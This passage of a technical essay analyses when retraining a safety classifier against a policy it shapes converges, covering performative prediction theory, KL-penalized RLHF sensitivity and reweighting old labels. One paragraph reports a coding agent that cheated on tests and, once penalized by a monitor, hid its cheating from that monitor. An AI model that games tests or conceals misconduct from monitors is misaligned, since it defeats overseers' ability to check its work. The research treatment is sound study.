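Let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss at least (γ/2)d² higher than the stable model's. Evaluating the optimal model on its own data instead can lower its loss by at most L_z·L·d. The optimal model's loss must be no higher than the stable model's when each is evaluated on its own data, so L_z·L·d must be at least (γ/2)d², which gives the bound.

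For the coin with μ = 0.2 and L = 0.2, L_z is 1 and γ is 2 as long as predictions stay between 0 and 1. The bound is then 0.2, while the true distance between the stable and optimal models is 0.083. Perdomo and colleagues derive a similar bound on the difference in performative risk between the two models. For this coin, that bound is 0.44, about a hundred times the actual difference of 0.004.

None of this limits the error rate itself. With μ = 0.05 and L = 0.2, the stable model correctly gives heads a 56% probability when x = +1, so predicting the likelier side is wrong 44% of the time. The optimal model is hardly better, with 43% errors, because the coin is close to fair.

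The stable model can also be the worst one available. Suppose the coin has no bias of its own but responds strongly to predictions, landing heads with probability 1/2 + 0.8θx, where θ lies between −1/2 and 1/2. All the conditions of the theorem hold, with ρ = 0.8. Starting from the model with θ = 0.5, retraining gives:

| Round | θ | Actual chance of heads when x = +1 | Wrong bets | Performative risk |
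|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 90% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 82% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 75.6% | 24.4% | 0.189 |
| Limit | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

The first model predicts heads with certainty, which is slightly overconfident, so retraining moves its prediction toward 90%. The weaker prediction makes the coin fairer, so the model must be corrected again. Each new model fits the latest data better than the one it replaces, but retraining ends at the model with the highest performative risk. The distance bound holds here, but it allows a distance of 0.8 in a range only 1 wide.

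Perdomo and colleagues proved that the performative risk can be concave, as it is here, even when their convergence conditions hold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites two earlier papers that give cases where stable solutions maximize the performative risk. It lists as an open question which kinds of distribution map would make stable points optimal.

### Measuring change in predictions

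Requiring the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters rules out neural networks, whose loss has many separate minima, and people rarely react to a model's parameters anyway. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore state the conditions in terms of predictions. They measure the distance between two models by the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on the original population. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the prediction, a condition that squared error always meets.

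They also change the measure of shift. The chi-squared divergence between two models' data distributions may be at most s times the squared distance between the models. Retraining then shrinks distances by a factor of at most

√(C·s) · M / γ

Here M is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the prediction. C limits how much the shift can shrink the measured disagreement between two models. The mean squared difference between their predictions on the original population must be at most C times that on any shifted population. This holds if deployment never makes any kind of input more than C times rarer. The proof follows the same steps as before, but uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in place of the earth mover's distance.

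This result requires a set of models in which the average of any two is also in the set. Neural networks of a fixed size don't form such a set. For networks trained on squared error, the factor doubles, and retraining converges only to the neighbourhood of a stable classifier. The neighbourhood shrinks as the network gets better at approximating the ideal predictions.

Mofakhami and colleagues apply the theorem to their model of loan applicants who reapply once after a rejection. The chance of rejection is the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and predictions lie between 0 and 1 − δ. The factor for networks is 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 only if δ exceeds two-thirds. The guarantee therefore applies only to a lender that rejects even its safest applicants more than two-thirds of the time. In experiments on credit data with a small network, retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theorem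 predicts. The theorem does not cover the other two values they tried, 0.1 and 0.4.

Chi-squared divergence is a demanding measure because it is infinite when one model leads to inputs that never occur under the other. The earth mover's distance would allow such inputs, but Mofakhami and colleagues show that the theorem fails if this distance replaces chi-squared. In their counterexample, the model multiplies its input by a scale factor, and retraining sets the new factor to 3.75 divided by the old one. If the factor starts at 1.5, it alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever, whatever the sensitivity.

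### Stability on average over many models

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* removes all conditions on the distribution map by requiring a different kind of stability. It uses no-regret algorithms, which choose a model in each round and then learn how well it did. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever data arrive.

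The paper proves that if a learner runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then uses one of the T models at random, the mixture is stable up to an error of regret/T. This means that no single model would beat the mixture by more than that error on the combined data that the T models produce. The no-regret guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data, so it also holds for a population that responds to the model, whether or not its response is smooth.

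In the last example in the table of failures, suppose the learner retrains on all outcomes so far instead of only the latest, which here means predicting their average. Starting from 0, the models are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. About half the outcomes are zeros and half are ones, and the best single prediction for such data is 1/2. After 1,000 rounds, the theorem guarantees that the mixture is within 0.008 of stable on average. In this case it is also close to optimal, with a loss near 0.25 instead of 1.

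The error shrinks roughly as 1/T for strongly convex losses and as 1/√T for losses that are only convex. The result also covers several learners who share a population, such as competing navigation apps. Earlier convergence results for that setting required the squares of the learners' ratios ρ to add up to less than 1, so they allowed at most three learners with ρ = 0.5.

However, the individual models in the mixture need not be stable, and in the example none of them is. The population also has to respond to the particular model the learner draws. To apply this to a safety classifier, the developer would have to keep every past classifier with the policy trained against it, and serve users from a randomly chosen pair. A single stable model also counts as a mixture, so the coin that ends up with a 50% error rate is stable in this sense too.

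### Just above the limit

A developer who wants one stable classifier will have difficulty finding it when ρ is at or above 1, even though one often exists. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists for any finite L if the loss is continuous and convex and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded, convex set.

At exactly ρ = 1, a small change to retraining is enough to make it converge. Suppose the outcome is 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Plain retraining from 0 alternates between 0 and 1. Halpern iteration pulls each new model back toward the first one, by half the distance, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. This gives 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching the stable model at 0.5.

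*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such fixes stop working almost immediately above 1. It proves that finding an approximately stable model is then PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but computer scientists doubt that an efficient general method for finding one exists.

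Their construction hides an arbitrary fixed-point problem inside a performative one. They choose a loss for which retraining returns the outcome itself, g(θ). Then they take any map F whose fixed points are hard to find and set

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λF(θ)

A model is stable exactly when F leaves it unchanged. If F stretches distances by at most a factor of K, the sensitivity of g is at most 1 + λK, which approaches 1 as λ approaches 0. But g moves each model only λ times as far as F does, so the search for a stable model has to be 1/λ times as precise.

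How far ρ can exceed 1 before the problem becomes hard therefore depends on the error the developer will accept. For an error of 0.001 in the paper's measure, some cases with ρ of at most 1.07 are already hard, even with squared-error loss and outcomes that are a linear function of the parameters plus a constant. Efficient algorithms exist when ρ exceeds 1 by at most a small amount, which shrinks with the accepted error.

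Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. If an algorithm can learn about the distribution map only by trying a model and seeing what retraining returns, then in the worst case the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These results are for worst cases with many parameters. In the one-parameter example with outcome 1 + 1.5θ, two rounds of retraining are enough to determine the line and solve for the stable model, θ = −2. The results also don't conflict with the one on no-regret algorithms, because those algorithms find a stable mixture of models rather than a single stable model.

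An obvious way to get ρ below 1 is to raise γ by penalizing large parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the stable models that mattered. In the same one-parameter example, if we add θ² to the loss, retraining returns half the outcome, 0.5 + 0.75θ, and converges to θ = 2. The outcome there is 4, so the prediction is half what it should be, and the model that was stable under the original loss is at θ = −2.

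Strategic classification has more structure than these problems, so finding a stable classifier could be easier. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that it is easier in the standard form, but the complexity of the problem there is still open. They prove that it is hard in a version where the Jury also influences the Contestant's cost of changing, for instance through audits. A developer who sets the penalty weight η has similar influence. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that it is hard to find even a locally optimal classifier, meaning one that no change to a single person's label would improve.

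### Systems that act over many steps

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) introduced a setting in which a policy that acts over many steps takes the place of the classifier. Deploying a policy can change both the rewards and the transition probabilities, which determine what state follows each action. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the environment that results from deploying it.

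Their simplest example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − 0.2θ for a and 1/2 + 0.2θ for b. Always choosing b is stable and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Choosing a with probability 1/4 gives the maximum average reward, 0.525. This policy isn't stable, because the reward is then 0.55 for b and only 0.45 for a. A learner that retrains would stop choosing a, and the reward for b would fall back to 0.5.

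Without a penalty, the total reward is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. That is the case in which retraining can jump between extremes. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract λ/2 times the sum of the squared visit counts, and prove that repeated retraining converges if

λ > 12 · S^1.5 · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) · h⁴

Here S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions, and h is the effective number of steps (10 for a discount factor of 0.9). With ten states, h = 10 and both sensitivities at 0.001, λ must exceed about 197,000. If there are four actions and the reward per step is at most 1, the total reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 247,000. The reward would have almost no effect on a policy trained this way, and the policy would spread its visits as evenly as possible.

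Mandal and colleagues bound the reward their method loses relative to a stable policy and to an optimal one. Both bounds shrink to zero as the sensitivities do, but the bound for stability grows with the sixth power of h. They also tested retraining in a grid world where one agent steers a shared actor and other agents can overrule that agent. Retraining converged only when λ was large enough. With λ fixed at 1, it failed to converge when the other agents responded very sharply to small differences in value.

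Mixtures removed the conditions on the distribution map in performative prediction, but Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that they do so only partly in performative reinforcement learning. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no single alternative policy would earn a higher average reward in the environments that the mixture brings about. It is locally stable if no small change to the policies would increase that reward. Mandal gives an algorithm that reaches local stability in any environment, however abruptly the environment responds to the policies. In each state, the algorithm repeatedly multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value and with how often the policy visits that state.

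Global stability is not always achievable. In Mandal's example, a policy earns nothing unless it survives a chain of steps. At each step, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of failure, say 20%. The environment has two versions, A and B, which differ in which action is safe, and deploying a policy always produces the version in which that policy does worse.

In a ten-step example, a mixture contains policies that choose almost evenly between the actions, with half of them facing version A and half version B. Each policy survives with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. Switching one step to A's safe action helps in A exactly as much as it hurts in B, so the average doesn't change and the mixture is locally stable. But switching all ten steps gives certain survival in A and an 11% chance in B, for an average of 55%. Mandal proves that for every mixture, some alternative policy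 does better, and with these numbers the gain is at least a sixteenth of the value of certain survival. With only one step, the two kinds of stability are the same.

To get global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities always stay within a distance ε_P of a fixed reference, though they may change abruptly within that range. The possible gain from switching to another policy then falls over time to at most ε_P·h³ times the discount factor. For a discount factor of 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 9, while the total reward is at most 10.

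Mandal describes such a floor as unavoidable, but the evidence for its size is weaker than this claim suggests. The main lower bound, about 0.011 with the same numbers, applies only to algorithms given a limited number of runs, about 8,300 in the smallest case the theorem covers. More data might remove that floor. A two-step version of the survival chain gives a floor that no amount of data can remove, but it is only about 0.00005.

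The theorem places no condition on how the rewards respond, so the floor disappears if deployment changes only the rewards. This happens when a developer retrains the classifier after each round and nothing else changes, since new scores alter the reward for an answer but not the prompts users send. A mixture of policies could then become globally stable no matter how erratically the classifier changed. But Mandal's algorithm stores a separate value for every action in every state, which isn't feasible when the actions are all the texts a language model could write.

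## Does a policy trained against a classifier meet those conditions?

The convergence theorem assumes a limit on how far the data move when the classifier changes. A bank would have to estimate that limit from its customers' behaviour, but we can calculate it for a policy trained with a KL penalty, because the exact optimum is π(y) = π0(y)·exp(score(y)/η)/Z.

### The sensitivity of a penalized policy

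Suppose a retrained classifier changes the score of each output y by h(y), and no score changes by more than δ. We can make the change gradually, by using score(y) + t·h(y) and letting t go from 0 to 1. Differentiating the formula gives

rate of change of π(y) = π(y) · [h(y) − average of h under π] / η

Outputs whose scores rise by more than the average become likelier. Summing over any set A of outputs gives a covariance:

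rate of change of π(A) = (1/η) · Cov(1_A, h)

Here 1_A is 1 for outputs in A and 0 otherwise. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of 1_A is at most 1/2, and that of h is at most δ, because h stays between −δ and δ. The rate is therefore at most δ/(2η), and so is the total change as t goes from 0 to 1. This holds for every set A, so the old and new policies are at most δ/(2η) apart in total variation.

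The sensitivity is therefore L = 1/(2η), if the distance between two classifiers is the largest difference between their scores on any output. For small changes, the bound is nearly exact. With two equally likely outputs and η = 0.1, raising one score by 0.01 and lowering the other by 0.01 moves 4.98% of the probability, compared with a bound of 5%. The convergence theorem uses the earth mover's distance, which equals total variation if any two different outputs are a distance of 1 apart.

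L is below 1 when η is above 0.5. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) shows why 1 is a natural limit. The goal is to produce prediction sets (sets of labels) that contain the true label with a chosen probability on the data a stable model produces. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no method with a limited amount of data can guarantee this for every distribution map of that sensitivity, unless its sets include every possible label. If L is below 1, the guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at η = 1 (L = 0.5) and 100 at η = 0.556 (L = 0.9).

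The impossibility proof uses a single input whose label becomes more or less likely depending on the prediction. A policy can't have this effect, because the classifier's prediction doesn't change whether a given output is harmful. An L above 1 therefore shows only that the general guarantees no longer cover the policy, not that the policy is beyond control.

With scores between 0 and 1, a penalty weight of η = 0.5 also keeps every density ratio below e², or about 7.4. In the running example, training at this weight cuts harmful outputs from 2% to 0.49% and raises the miss rate only from 0.05% to 0.064%. At η = 0.1, the harmful output rate and the miss rate both ended at 0.14%. A weight of 0.5 therefore still allows a useful reduction in harm, but it is much less useful for teaching a policy something it rarely does, because it can raise a 0.1% success rate to at most 0.73%.

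At η = 0.1, changing the scores by up to 0.01 could move 5% of the probability, so a bound on total variation is too coarse to be much use for a kind of output that makes up 0.14% of the total. A bound on ratios is more informative. If no score changes by more than δ, then exp(score/η) and the normalizing constant Z each change by at most a factor of e^(δ/η), so no output becomes more than e^(2δ/η) times as likely. Here that factor is 1.22, so the 0.14% could rise to at most 0.17%.

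Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a similar bound for policies that act over many steps and receive a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading their choices. The bound also covers a KL penalty, which is an entropy bonus plus a fixed reward of η·log π0(y) that cancels when we compare two classifiers. Under this bound, the distribution of actions in each state moves by at most δ/(2η(1 − g)), where g is the discount factor. With g = 0.99, η would have to exceed 50 to keep L below 1. If a classifier scores only a language model's finished answer, the whole answer counts as one action and η still only has to exceed 0.5.

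### Penalty weights in practice

Multiplying the rewards and η by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a penalty weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Reward models for RLHF usually work on a log-odds scale, where a difference of 1 between two responses predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time.

| Training run | Reward | η | L per unit of reward |
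|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Lee and colleagues, pass/fail runs | 0 or 1 | 0.001 | 500 |
| *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Log-odds | 0.05 | 10 |
| Wolf and colleagues | Log-odds | 0.0001 | 5,000 |

All four values are far above 1. The 0.05 in the third row can't be compared directly with the 0.001 in the second, because log-odds rewards aren't confined to a range of 1. If they span 10 units, 0.05 is equivalent to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer would need η above 5 to bring L below 1 on that scale. At η = 0.05, raising an output's reward by one unit multiplies its probability relative to another output by about 485 million.

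These values of L describe exact optima, which real training may never reach. If each training step multiplies an output's probability by exp(a·score) and rescales, k steps from the base policy produce the optimal policy for a penalty weight of 1/(ka). Stopping early therefore also limits the sensitivity, at least for this idealized kind of training.

### Near ties

Without a penalty or early stopping, no finite L limits how far the policy's outputs shift when the classifier's scores change. Suppose a safe output scores 0.900 and a harmful one scores 0.901. A policy that maximizes the score always produces the harmful one. If retraining raises the first score by 0.001 and lowers the second by 0.001, the policy always produces the safe one. The total variation distance between the policy's output distributions before and after retraining is 1 for a score change of 0.001, so L must be at least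 1,000, and closer scores raise that minimum without limit. With a KL penalty at η = 0.1 and a base policy that gives both outputs equal probability, the same retraining shifts only 0.5% of the probability from the harmful output to the safe one.

Best-of-n has the same problem, even though its density ratios are bounded. If the base policy produces two outputs with probability 1/2 each, best-of-four returns the higher-scoring one 15/16 of the time. When the scores swap order, that output's probability drops to 1/16, a shift of 0.875 in total variation, however small the change in scores. Yet neither output becomes more than 1.875 times as likely as under the base policy. The bound on the density ratio limits the damage from one round of selection, but not how much the policy changes from one classifier to the next. This could matter for a classifier that gives nearly all safe outputs almost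 the same score, since slight changes in the scores could then reorder most of them.

Xu proves that such jumps can occur whenever two or more actions tie for best in some state and a rule picks one of them. An arbitrarily small change in the reward can then make the policy switch. Splitting the probability evenly among m tied actions doesn't help, because breaking the tie still moves (m − 1)/m of it, which is at least half. To prove this, Xu raises the long-run value of one tied action by a small amount, then works backward to a reward function that produces the new values. That function differs from the original by less than twice the amount. The best achievable total reward never jumps, so two policies can earn almost the same reward and behave completely differently.

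Pass/fail rewards create many exact ties, because every passing output earns the same reward. A KL penalty breaks these ties by keeping passing outputs in the same relative proportions as under the base policy. But it doesn't remove the jump at the threshold, where a tiny change in score can change the reward from 0 to 1. In the running example, 90% of the base policy's outputs are safe and score exactly 0.90. If the developer trains on pass/fail rewards at η = 0.1, raising the threshold from 0.89 to 0.91 makes all of these outputs fail. Only the misses still pass, so the miss rate rises from 0.056% to 92%.

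The jump is smaller if scores are spread out. Mahrous and Di Pietro derive L for a bank that lends to applicants who score above a cutoff. If a loan changes the chance of repayment by λ, and the density of applicants' scores is at most B, then L = λB. A similar bound holds for a policy trained on pass/fail rewards. If a share P of the base policy's outputs pass, and raising the threshold makes a share m of all its outputs switch from passing to failing, the optimal policy moves by at most m/P for any η. Suppose 90% of outputs pass at a threshold of 0.80, and 1% score between 0.80 and 0.82. Raising the threshold to 0.82 moves the policy by at most 1.1%, so L is about 0.56 over that range.

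The experimental evidence for jumps is suggestive. Xu trained two versions of a 72-billion-parameter model on safety, human values and general tasks, slightly changing the safety reward for one of them. The two scored very differently on several safety and values benchmarks. A third version, trained with about 200 ambiguous prompts removed, also differed a lot from the first. But the experiment compared only one model per setup, and Xu notes that training noise alone can make runs differ, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

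Xu also discusses a coding agent that had learned to cheat on its tests. When its developers penalized reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, the agent passed more tests honestly, but when it did cheat, the monitor caught almost none of it. Although the agent jumped from open to hidden cheating, Xu acknowledges that the size of the change in reward is unknown, so the case doesn't show that a small change was enough to cause the jump.

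### Error counts and neural networks

The theorem also requires a smooth and strongly convex loss, and a count of misses is neither. If the parameter is the threshold, a harmful output that scores 0.85 has a loss of 1 for thresholds up to 0.85 and 0 above that. The loss is not smooth because it jumps at 0.85. It is also not convex, because a convex loss never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The loss is 1 at a threshold of 0.7 and 0 at 0.9, so a convex loss could be at most 0.5 at 0.8, but this one is 1.

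Developers normally train classifiers on a smooth loss instead, such as squared error. But for a neural network this loss isn't strongly convex in the weights, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the scores.

Mofakhami and colleagues proved a version of the theorem that avoids this problem, but it requires √(C·s)·M/γ to be below 1. With squared error and scores from 0 to 1, M/γ is 1. In the running example at η = 0.1, training makes the blocked harmful outputs about 2,700 times rarer, so C is at least 2,700. A small change to the misses' score alone moves the policy enough that s is at least 270. That puts √(C·s)·M/γ above 800. Retraining could still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

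### When the family contains the true rule

Retraining can work even if L is infinite, provided the classifier family contains the true labelling rule, which scores each output with its actual probability of being safe. Training changes how often a policy writes a given output, but not whether that output is harmful. Under squared error, the true rule has the lowest expected loss on every output, and therefore on any mixture of outputs. Retraining can't find a better classifier however the policy responds, so the true rule is stable at any sensitivity. With unlimited data, retraining finds this rule in one round if the policy gives every output nonzero probability.

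*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a related result that doesn't need the true rule. A predictor is multicalibrated if its predictions are right on average within each of many overlapping groups, at each predicted value. If a predictor is multicalibrated up to error ε on the data it induces, it is stable up to 2ε for losses like squared error.

An exactly optimized policy preserves some calibration, because KL-penalized training multiplies the probability of all outputs with the same prompt and score by the same factor. If 95% of the outputs scoring 0.95 on a prompt were safe before training, 95% of them are safe afterwards. So if a classifier is calibrated on every prompt before training, the miss rate can't exceed 1 minus the threshold, however strong the optimization. The classifier in the running example is far from calibrated, because the outputs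 it scores at 0.99 are all harmful. A real training run might also change the mix of outputs that share a score.

A classifier that is too simple for its task can go around in circles. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful output, A and B, which are equally common under the base policy. The classifier has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and it scores A at 1 − θ and B at θ. (Safe outputs have fixed scores and don't matter here.) Both kinds should score 0, but this family can lower one score only by raising the other. If a is the share of A among the harmful outputs, retraining with squared error sets θ = a. The policy then responds with

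a = 1 / (1 + exp((2θ − 1)/η))

| Training | θ in successive rounds |
|---|---|
| η = 1, latest data only | 0.60, 0.45, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, … |
| η = 0.1, latest data only | 0.60, 0.12, 1.00, 0.00, 1.00, … |
| η = 0.1, data from all rounds | 0.60, 0.12, 0.56, 0.45, 0.52, 0.50, … |

The only stable value is θ = 0.5. Near it, each round of retraining on the latest data multiplies θ's distance from 0.5 by 1/(2η) and moves θ to the other side. The theorem's limit is exact in this example, so retraining converges when η is above 0.5 and doesn't when it is below. With η = 0.1, the policy's harmful outputs alternate between almost all A and almost all B, and each new classifier catches only the kind that the policy has just produced. Training on the data from all rounds ends the cycle here, though both kinds still score 0.5 instead of 0.

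If the classifier could score A and B separately, it could give both a score of 0 and keep those scores. But it needs labelled examples of both, and when θ is close to 1, only about one in 20,000 of the latest policy's harmful outputs is an A. A good family of classifiers is therefore not enough if part of the data has no labels.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies an extreme version of this problem, in which a decision-maker learns the outcome only for the cases it accepts. A bank, for example, never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In the paper's proof, every case has the label 1. The feature x is −1 in 90% of cases and +1 in the rest, and the model predicts a label of 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ lies between 0 and some maximum. If the model is fitted to every case, the best θ is 0. But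 a model with any positive θ accepts only the cases with x = +1, and the best θ for those cases is the maximum. Retraining on accepted cases can therefore end as far from the best model as the parameter range allows, even though the population doesn't respond to the model.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a worst-case loss for the missing labels, based on upper and lower limits on the probability of a positive label. For a linear model with log loss, one round of this method produces a model within (R/γ)·w of the one trained on all the labels. R is the size of the largest feature vector, and w is the average gap between the limits, counting labelled cases as 0. If 10% of cases lack labels and their limits are 20 percentage points apart, w is 0.02. An AI developer has an easier option, which is to have experts label the blocked outputs too.

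A nearly correct classifier is only partly protected. Tang and colleagues bound a reward model's average error under the new policy by its root-mean-square error in training times √(1 + χ²). With scores from 0 to 1, this factor can reach 1.5 at η = 0.5 and 74 at η = 0.1.

### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues consider in an appendix whether iterated RLHF meets Perdomo and colleagues' conditions. They conclude that its distribution map generally has no finite sensitivity, because small changes in the reward model can lead to large changes in the policy. They trained their policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a KL penalty. The penalty makes L finite at the exact optimum, but L is then 5,000 per unit of reward, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Their expectation that a stable reward model would no longer be overoptimized is too optimistic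 for a misspecified model. In the example with A and B, the classifier at θ = 0.5 is stable but still gives every harmful output a score of 0.5.

The experiments used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the large model labeled the better response in each pair. The team then trained a new proxy on these labels and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

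Retraining reduced overoptimization even though L was huge. The most reliable recipe was to train each proxy on the data from all rounds so far and restart the policy from its original weights. The gap between the proxy's scores and the large model's scores narrowed each round. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every recipe.

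Training on only the latest data, or on a constant-size sample from all rounds, also beat a single round but did less well than training on all the data. For the smaller proxies, averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. For the larger proxies, averaging the reward models' scores came close to the best recipe by the fourth round.

The levelling off after three rounds is only weak evidence that the reward model was approaching a stable point. When developers keep the data from every round, only a quarter of it is new in the fourth, so the reward model tends to change less each time even if the policy keeps changing sharply. Wolf and colleagues compared each proxy with the large model, which shows how accurate the proxy was. Testing for stability would require comparing each proxy with the previous one on the same outputs, and repeating each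 training run with several seeds to separate the effect of the new proxy from noise.

If retraining cycled instead of converging, a developer could use the no-regret methods from *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, which work for any distribution map. But these methods can require thousands of deployments, and here each deployment means training a policy. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents algorithms that also work without any continuity condition and need exponentially fewer deployments.

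### Retraining on old labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests whether misspecification causes overoptimization. If the true reward lies outside the model's family, the best approximation on the base policy's outputs can differ from the best one on the optimized policy's outputs. The paper therefore retrains the reward model using only the old labelled pairs. It weights each pair by the product of its two responses' density ratios, so responses that have become likelier count more.

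In a small demonstration of the idea, the policy chooses a point in a square, and the true reward is a wavy surface over that square. The reward model is a network with four hidden units, too few to fit the whole surface. At first it is accurate near the base policy's choices, but as the policy moves away from them, the true reward rises and then falls. Retraining the same network with the new weights makes it accurate near the policy's current choices. After three rounds, the policy is close to optimal, while ordinary training stalls much earlier.

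The method also helped language models. The team trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarize posts, and scored the summaries with a large reward model. Averaged over three runs, the share of summaries that scored above the reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 71.4% with two rounds and 73.6% with three.

Much of the gain may have another cause, though. In each new round, the team also measured the KL penalty from the previous policy instead of the original one. In a comparison with one run per method, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time and the full method with three rounds won 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the first reward model reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. At the exact optimum, three rounds with a moving reference give

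π(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp[(score₁(y) + score₂(y) + score₃(y))/η]

This is the same as training once on the average of the three scores with a third of the penalty weight. The procedure therefore combines several reward models and allows a larger total shift. It also triples L if all three scores change together. Weakening the penalty in ordinary training also helped, but less than the full method.

The language experiments also applied only a weak version of the correction. Raw density ratios vary so much that a few pairs could dominate the retraining, so the team raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training, but even a power of 0.03 reduces a weight of one million to about 1.5.

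## Can the bound be recomputed from data already collected?

The off-policy correction used density ratios to retrain a reward model on old labels. A developer can use the same ratios to estimate the miss rate of an unchanged classifier under a new policy without new labels.

### Counting each label by its density ratio

Since the new miss rate p weights each of the base policy's misses by its density ratio, a developer can estimate it from n labelled base-policy outputs:

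p ≈ (sum of the density ratios of the observed misses) / n

Importance weighting estimates the error rate after training by weighting each labelled output by how much more likely training made it. In the running example, training at η = 0.1 made each miss 2.73 times as likely. Suppose the developer had labelled 20,000 outputs instead of 3,000 and found ten misses, a raw rate of 0.05%. The reweighted estimate would be 10 × 2.73 / 20,000, or 0.14%, which is the trained policy's true miss rate. The actual 3,000 labels include no misses, so their reweighted estimate is zero whatever the weights are.

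Best-of-100 is a harder case. The density ratio is 100·F^99, and the developer can estimate F, the share of outputs that score lower, without any labels. Suppose that 10,000 labelled outputs contain ten misses, a raw rate of 0.1%, and that their scores are spread out as follows:

| Misses | Percentile of their scores | Density ratio of each | Contribution to the estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5 | 60.9 | 1.22% |
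| 3 | 99 | 37.0 | 1.11% |
| 5 | 95 | 0.62 | 0.03% |

Two of the 10,000 labels account for half of the 2.36% estimate of p. If the base policy had produced only one of those two outputs, or if an expert had mistakenly labeled one harmless, the estimate would have been 1.75%.

### How much the old labels are worth

The effective sample size is a rough measure of how much information the weighting leaves. The usual formula divides the square of the sum of the ratios by the sum of their squares. The ratios average 1 under the base policy, and their squares average 1 + χ², so for large n

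effective sample size ≈ n / (1 + χ²)

In the running example, χ² is 0.11, so 3,000 labels give an effective sample size of about 2,700. For best-of-100, χ² is 49.25, so 10,000 labels give an effective sample size of only 199.

| Selection | Worth of 10,000 base-policy labels |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 7,500 |
| Best of 4 | 4,375 |
| Best of 16 | 1,211 |
| Best of 100 | 199 |
| Best of 1,000 | 20 |

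Tibshirani and colleagues call the formula a heuristic, but it worked well in their wing-noise experiment. Weighting made the coverage of their intervals vary more across random splits. When they ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only as many points as the formula gave, the coverage varied by almost the same amount.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) also supports the formula by proving that the error of a reweighted estimate shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n if and only if χ² is finite. In large samples, the size of the largest ratio makes no difference. If χ² is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly as labels are added. For one family of heavy-tailed ratios, halving the error can take eight times as many labels instead of four.

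The largest ratio does matter when the calibration data contain no misses. The rule of three, applied to 199 effective labels, gives an upper bound of 1.5% on p, which is too low. Suppose the misses are the top-scoring 0.03% of outputs. The base policy then has a 5% chance of producing none in 10,000 draws, while best-of-100 returns a miss 3% of the time. So 10,000 labels with no misses support a bound no lower than 3%, which is the simple bound Bq (100 × 0.03%).

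### Setting a threshold with weighted data

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced, uses the ratios to choose a threshold. The unweighted version assumes the new output is equally likely to be any of the 3,001. After a shift, outputs with high ratios are more likely to be the new one. Given all 3,001 outputs but not their order, the chance that a particular one is the new output is its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios.

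For a given threshold, the developer therefore calculates

(ratios of the calibration misses + ratio of the new output) / (ratios of all calibration outputs + ratio of the new output)

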